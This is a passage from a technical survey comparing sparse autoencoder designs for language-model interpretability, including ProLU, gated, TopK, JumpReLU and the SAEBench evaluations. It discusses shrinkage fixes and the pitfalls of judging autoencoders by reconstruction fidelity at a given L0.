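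The change of winner at 25 is therefore weak evidence about the penalties, because the earlier winner may have lost its lead at higher L0 or may have kept it but not been tested there. The gap in the data is consistent with the substitute gradients pushing thresholds up, since a design with higher thresholds would need an unusually small coefficient to reach a high L0.

These results come from one layer of one small model. The post compares sparsity and fidelity but doesn't assess whether the features are interpretable or how many are high-frequency, which is where the tanh penalty had failed two months earlier. There is little later evidence. Gao and colleagues included the straight-through version in a comparison, but the autoencoders released with SAEBench don't include ProLU. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists seven designs among the SAEBench autoencoders, including p-annealing.

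### Consistent scaling or helpful gradients

Taggart designed ProLU to make scaling consistent, but he later doubted that this was why it worked. L1 is only a stand-in for L0, so an incorrect gradient that happens to point toward a lower L0 might do better on what researchers want, even if it does worse on the loss.

He tested the idea by predicting that ProLU autoencoders would be no better than ReLU ones, and possibly worse, when he plotted squared error against L1. He also thought that the better designs might have more L1 for each active feature. The first prediction mostly held. Plain ReLU autoencoders were on the frontier along its whole length, although the straight-through version joined them at the less sparse end. The plot of L1 against L0 also suggested that ProLU features were less shrunken. (Taggart had not recorded the sum of the square roots, so he couldn't draw the matching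 curve for autoencoders trained with that penalty.)

This test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because consistent scaling predicts the same results. For an isolated feature, no activation function can achieve a lower loss under L1 than a ReLU with a bias. In the example with strengths of 2 and 10, the average loss is 5.75 for the ReLU and 5.83 for ProLU, which has a higher L1. Yet even without substitute gradients, ProLU does better on the real goal, which is lower squared error at the same L0.

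Taggart also saw that reduced shrinkage was compatible with either explanation. Training might keep a ReLU autoencoder's biases close to zero to limit the errors they cause in magnitude, and the autoencoder would then be worse at filtering out unwanted activations.

The failed variants in his reply to the OpenAI commenter are more informative because they computed the same function as the successful one, with the same consistent scaling, and differed only in which slopes were substitutes. If he remembered the results correctly, consistent scaling alone does not produce the gain. It is still unclear whether the successful gradients help by lowering L0 or just by training the thresholds competently.

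Earlier evidence also counts against magnitudes as the main cause. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the features of a trained baseline autoencoder a learned scale and shift, which can undo the offset from a bias, the reconstructions improved only a little. ProLU's larger effect may be on which features are active. Because its threshold doesn't reduce the magnitudes of active features, the encoder can set it high enough to exclude interference, and the decoder can then learn from cleaner activations.

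One way to isolate the effect of the straight-through gradients would be to use them with an ordinary ReLU, which would remove the consistent scaling. Taggart was curious about this but did not expect it to work well. His best guess was that the straight-through gradients, combined with an L1 penalty, point more directly toward a lower L0, but he wrote that he still felt he was missing something.

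## How the fixes compared with gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders

Between April and July 2024, researchers introduced the gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, which have since replaced the baseline in most work. Each design builds part of a shrinkage fix into training. All three reconstruct better than the baseline at the same L0, and the few fixes tested against them mostly did worse on that measure. However, researchers never tested most of the fixes against them, and better reconstruction at a given L0 has turned out to be an unreliable sign of better features.

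### Gated autoencoders

A gated autoencoder computes two numbers for each feature, one to decide whether it is active and one to estimate its strength. Write m for the encoder output before any bias. Then

gate = m + b_gate

magnitude = ReLU(rm + b_mag)

where r is a learned positive scale. The activation equals the magnitude if the gate is above zero, and is zero otherwise. This is the same function as a baseline encoder with a learned scale and shift added afterwards, but here all the parts train together.

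Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the L1 penalty only to the gate:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gateᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The on-off decision gives the gate no usable gradient, so the last term trains the gate to reconstruct the input as well. This reconstruction, x̂_gate, uses the positive gate values as activations and a frozen copy of the decoder.

In the one-feature case, the gate therefore has the same loss as a baseline autoencoder, so it shrinks by the same λ/2. With λ = 1, a true strength of 2 gives a gate of 1.5, and a true strength of 0.4 leaves the feature off. But the reconstruction uses the magnitude, which has no penalty and can be exactly 2 in the first example.

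Freezing the decoder copy keeps the shrunken gate values from influencing the feature directions. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the last term train the decoder too, performance fell. This is further evidence that the L1 penalty harms directions as well as magnitudes.

The comparison between gated and baseline autoencoders used activations from the MLPs, attention layers and residual streams of a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A gated training step takes up to 50% more compute, so the baseline autoencoders had 50% more features to compensate. The gated design was still a Pareto improvement at every site. At many sites it needed only about half the L0 to recover the same share of the language model's loss. Its relative reconstruction bias γ was close to 1, so it had essentially no overall shrinkage.

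The gain in interpretability was much less clear. Raters who didn't know which design a feature came from answered whether they could interpret it, scored as 0 for "no", 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "yes". Across 342 features, the gated ones scored 0.13 higher on average, with an interval from 0 to 0.26, which the paper calls a 90% interval in one place and a 95% interval in another. A separate test of whether gated features were more interpretable gave p = 0.06. The data are compatible with a modest advantage or none, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude only that the two designs are similarly interpretable.

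### TopK and the GPT-2 comparison

A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest encoder outputs on each input and sets the rest to zero. It trains on squared error alone, so no penalty pulls the surviving activations down. Researchers can also set L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. TopK is similar to pruning a baseline autoencoder's weak activations, but the pruning happens throughout training, so the feature directions can adapt to it.

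A fixed k can keep a weak feature on one input and drop a strong one on another. With k = 2, TopK keeps the 0.2 when the encoder outputs are 5, 0.2 and 0.1, but drops the 3 when they are 5, 4 and 3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably be better to control the average number of active features, as BatchTopK later did.

They compared TopK with ReLU, ProLU and gated autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small:

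- **Squared error at a given L0.** With 32,768 features, TopK did better than ReLU and ProLU and about as well as gated.
- **Language-model loss at a given L0.** With 131,072 features, TopK did better than all the others, including both versions of ProLU.
- **Size.** At an L0 of 128, adding features reduced squared error faster for TopK than for ReLU, so the gap between them widened.
- **Language-model loss at a given squared error.** TopK reconstructions did less damage to the model's predictions than equally accurate reconstructions from the other designs.

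Gao and colleagues found that ProLU and the gated design improved considerably on ReLU, though TopK beat both. This supports Taggart's claim that ProLU beats the ReLU baseline.

The widening gap to TopK is a bad sign for the fixes that leave training unchanged, because researchers increasingly want very large autoencoders. Gao and colleagues searched for the best possible magnitudes in trained ReLU autoencoders and closed only part of the gap. Refitting the magnitudes after training is therefore unlikely to match TopK at larger sizes unless shrinkage accounts for most of the widening, which nobody has tested.

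Some of TopK's success may come from training methods that other designs could also use. In larger autoencoders, up to 90% of features died when Gao and colleagues did nothing to prevent it. To keep features alive, they initialized each encoder direction to equal its decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead features to model the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of features were dead in a 16-million-feature autoencoder.

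The main results for gated and TopK autoencoders are hard to compare directly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the comparisons differ in how they match the number of features, measure fidelity and handle dead features. For example, Gao and colleagues gave every design the same number of features, while in the gated comparison the baseline had more features than the gated autoencoder.

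### JumpReLU

JumpReLU combines ProLU's activation function with an L0 penalty, the most extreme of the concave penalties. Like ProLU, it passes an encoder output unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. ProLU uses the encoder bias as the threshold, while JumpReLU keeps an ordinary bias and adds a separate threshold θ. The L0 penalty, which replaces Taggart's L1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for each active feature regardless of its strength, so it causes no shrinkage.

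Training θ relies on the loss averaged over many inputs, which changes smoothly with the threshold. Each activation that a slightly higher θ switches off saves λ and adds some squared error, so the slope of this average is

p(θ) × (average added error − λ)

where p(θ) measures how many encoder outputs lie near the threshold. The threshold rises if those activations reduce the error by less than λ on average, and falls if they reduce it by more. For an isolated feature with the correct magnitude, switching off an activation of θ adds an error of θ², so the threshold settles at √λ. With λ = 0.25, features stronger than 0.5 are active at full strength and weaker ones are off.

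In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescale the data and estimate this slope from encoder outputs in a 0.001-wide window around the threshold. An activation of 10 therefore has no direct effect on a threshold of 1, but it has a large one under ProLU's straight-through gradients. Unlike ProLU's substitutes, the JumpReLU estimate also approximates a true gradient.

The L0 penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights train only on reconstruction error, as in a TopK autoencoder.

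Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, using three kinds of activation at each of three layers. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features and was trained on 8 billion tokens. The researchers call JumpReLU a mild improvement. At a given L0, it consistently damaged the language model's predictions less than the gated design, and it did at least as well as TopK, often slightly better. It also takes less compute to train, because it avoids the gated design's second reconstruction and TopK's partial sort of the activations.

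The designs again differed little in interpretability. Five people rated 405 features and gave all three types similar scores. Language-model explanations predicted JumpReLU activations slightly better than gated ones on average, but the results varied far more among features of the same type than between types.

This comparison left out ProLU because Gao and colleagues had already found that it reconstructed less faithfully than gated and TopK autoencoders. Later work thus excluded ProLU on the basis of one set of experiments on GPT-2 small. Those experiments are reasonable evidence against ProLU as Taggart trained it, but they are little evidence about the activation function, which JumpReLU also uses.

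### SAEBench

The comparisons so far judge autoencoders mainly by reconstruction. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues tested seven designs on eight measures, most of them closer to what researchers want to do with features. They used the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. All the autoencoders trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order and started with matching encoder and decoder directions. This is fairer to the baseline than giving only the new design the better starting point.

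Of the fixes for shrinkage, SAEBench includes only p-annealing, which lowers the exponent of the sparsity penalty during training. Below an L0 of 100, the ranking for reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B, from best to worst, was:

1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka
6. p-annealed
7. ReLU with L1

A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested groups of features, and each group must reconstruct the input without the features outside it. This encourages the smaller groups to learn general concepts. Between an L0 of 100 and 500, most of the designs performed about equally, but the p-annealed and L1 autoencoders still performed worse.

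The next table shows how the L1 autoencoder did on each measure, mainly with 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | What it tests | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether reconstructions preserve the model's predictions | Worst |
| Absorption | Whether a general feature stays active when a more specific one applies | Worst |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features removes a classifier's bias | Worst |
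| RAVEL | Whether an intervention changes one fact and leaves related facts alone | Worst |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting features for one class affects only that class | Worst |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single feature matches a known concept | Best above an L0 of 200 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous knowledge but little else | Comparable |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe when a feature is active | Not among its clear losses |

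Sparse probing gave the baseline its best result, but that result applies only to the largest autoencoders at an L0 above the usual range of 20 to 200, and all designs had similar sparse-probing scores. Faint activations also inflate the baseline's L0, so an L0 of 200 may mean fewer important features in a baseline autoencoder than in a TopK one.

The baseline also got better at removing spurious correlations as the number of features rose from about 16,000 to 65,000, while most other designs got worse, but its scores were still the lowest.

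p-annealing did better than L1 on all five measures where L1 came last. Since both use the same ReLU encoder, a change of penalty alone can improve features in ways that matter beyond reconstruction. This is stronger evidence for p-annealing than its earlier board-game results, because it comes from language models and covers several tasks.

p-annealing even beat the gated design consistently on absorption, although it reconstructed less faithfully. Absorption happens when one concept implies another. A feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of such words but stay off for the rest, because more specific features have taken over its role there. The autoencoder then uses one active feature where it would otherwise need two.

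This result is surprising, because a concave penalty seems to encourage absorption more than L1 does. Suppose a word has a general and a specific feature at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Representing them with two separate activations gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two needs an activation of √2, which lowers the L1 penalty by 29%, to 1.41. If the penalty is a^0.2, where a is the activation, the same change lowers it by 46%, from 2 to 1.07. Something else about training must have outweighed this effect, and Karvonen and colleagues do not explain what.

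### Comparisons in 2026

JumpReLU and BatchTopK have become the usual choices, and they perform similarly. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found almost identical F1 scores for the two at L0 values of 20 and 25. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a suite of JumpReLU autoencoders for the Qwen3 language models. The choice of JumpReLU relied on earlier reports of a slight advantage over gated and TopK autoencoders, so the suite is better evidence of JumpReLU's adoption than of its performance.

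The gated design had trouble outside ordinary language-model activations. In *WriteSAE* (2026), three versions of the gate failed in autoencoders trained on the internal memory of a recurrent model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. One switched off every feature in its first pass through the data, another stalled at an L0 of about 0.5, and the third had seven times the squared error at the same L0. BatchTopK and JumpReLU trained stably, but the JumpReLU autoencoder was not sparse, with about 1,142 of its 2,048 features active on average.

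On the Othello test of illegal-move detection, the gated design scored highest of the eight types that Cao and colleagues compared. These included L1, p-annealed, gated, TopK, BatchTopK and two designs that compare inputs with stored prototypes, but not JumpReLU or ProLU. F1 scores for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, despite similar L0 values. The comparison used only one autoencoder of each type, so the result is a useful counterexample to any fixed ranking but weak evidence that gating is generally better.

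Differences between training recipes can also be larger than differences between designs. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports how much removing individual features damages a language model's output. In autoencoders of the same size on Gemma-2-2B, removing JumpReLU features did more damage than removing TopK features, although a comparison across different models had shown the opposite. The gap was much larger between two JumpReLU autoencoders with different recipes, which had median damage of 2.06 and 0.51 on a logarithmic scale. One difference between the recipes was whether the decoder columns had length one, which changes how much each feature adds to the reconstruction.

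So comparing two published autoencoders may reveal little about their activation functions. SAEBench held most of the training recipe fixed, which is a reason to give its results more weight than comparisons between autoencoders from different teams.

### When better reconstruction means worse features

The evidence against the fixes comes mostly from curves of fidelity against L0. *Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, showed that such curves can favor the wrong autoencoder, because an autoencoder whose L0 is too low reconstructs its input better by mixing correlated features.

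In an extreme case, the artificial data had an average of 11 active features per input. At an L0 of 1 or 2, trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much of the variance as an autoencoder built from the true features, although the trained directions barely resembled the true ones. Judged by variance explained, a training method that recovered every feature perfectly would look like a failure at those L0 values.

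Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore proposed a way to find the right L0 from the decoder:

1. Project each input in a batch onto every decoder direction.
2. Sort all the projections from largest to smallest.
3. Read off the value at position n × b, where b is the number of inputs and n is somewhat larger than a plausible L0.

If each direction represents one feature, most directions should have a projection near zero on a typical input, because their features are absent. Directions that mix features have larger projections, because they pick up pieces of whatever features are present. In the artificial data, the projections were smallest at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 that this method selected matched the L0 with the best sparse-probing results. The researchers conclude that most autoencoders in common use have an L0 that is too low.

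The gated autoencoder's main result is that it needs half as many active features as the baseline for the same fidelity. This is an advantage if the baseline wastes activations on noise. But if the gated autoencoder's L0 is below the number of features present in the input, it could produce the same curve of fidelity against L0 by mixing features together.

The L1 autoencoder also came last on several SAEBench measures that don't depend on reconstruction, but the ranking on those measures differed from the ranking on fidelity. Between L0 values of 40 and 200, Matryoshka autoencoders were the best on five of the eight measures, despite reconstructing worse than TopK and BatchTopK.

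High-frequency features are another way to gain fidelity without better interpretability. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders have more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders do. Fewer than 0.06% of all features are this active, but in an autoencoder with 131,000 features that could be almost 80. Together they would account for at least eight or so active features per token on average. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest in *Jumping Ahead* that gated autoencoders may already be close to the best fidelity possible without such features. If so, part of JumpReLU's lead in fidelity over the gated design comes from features that many researchers would rather avoid.

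Overfitting can have a similar effect. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same artificial features into fewer dimensions, which increased the interference between them. Most autoencoders then explained less of the variance, as expected. Autoencoders that select features one at a time by matching pursuit, a relative of the gradient pursuit described earlier, explained more of it than before. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this increase to the autoencoders fitting the interference.

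### Which fixes never had a direct test

The table shows how each fix fared in direct comparisons with the newer designs.

| Fix | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting magnitudes | Gated, TopK | Closed only part of the gap |
| Raising thresholds after training | – | Suggested as a way to close part of the gap to gated, but not tested |
| Tanh with a ReLU encoder | – | Not tested |
| Fixed square root | – | Not tested |
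| Farrell's a/(a + ε) | – | Not tested |
| Reweighted L1 | TopK | More shrinkage, but fewer dead features on data with strongly overlapping features |
| p-annealing | Gated, TopK, JumpReLU | Worse reconstruction, but less absorption than gated |
| ProLU | Gated, TopK | Worse reconstruction |

The comparisons above left out fixes that had already shown gains over L1, and some of these address the baseline's main weakness, its choice of active features. Raising thresholds is the most notable omission. A baseline autoencoder trained with a weak penalty, then pruned and refitted, would have less shrinkage and fewer faint activations. None of the comparisons includes that combination, so they don't show how much of the newer designs' advantage it could recover.

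The existing tests were also narrow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried rescaling and shifting on a one-layer model, with the decoder directions frozen, whereas Wright and Sharkey had obtained about a third of their improvement by letting those directions change. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' result shows that correcting magnitudes is not enough, but it may underestimate what a fuller refit could do.

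Later studies have mostly compared new designs with ReLU autoencoders that lack a fix for shrinkage. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ReLU with BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ReLU with TopK, JumpReLU and gated. Neither includes p-annealing or ProLU.

Convenience probably contributed to this as much as test results did. In the second of these studies, the researchers wanted every autoencoder to have an L0 of about 64. With TopK they could set k to 64, but for ReLU and gated autoencoders they had to tune the penalty separately for each language model. Most of the fixes still require this tuning, and some add another setting, such as tanh's B or the p-annealing schedule.
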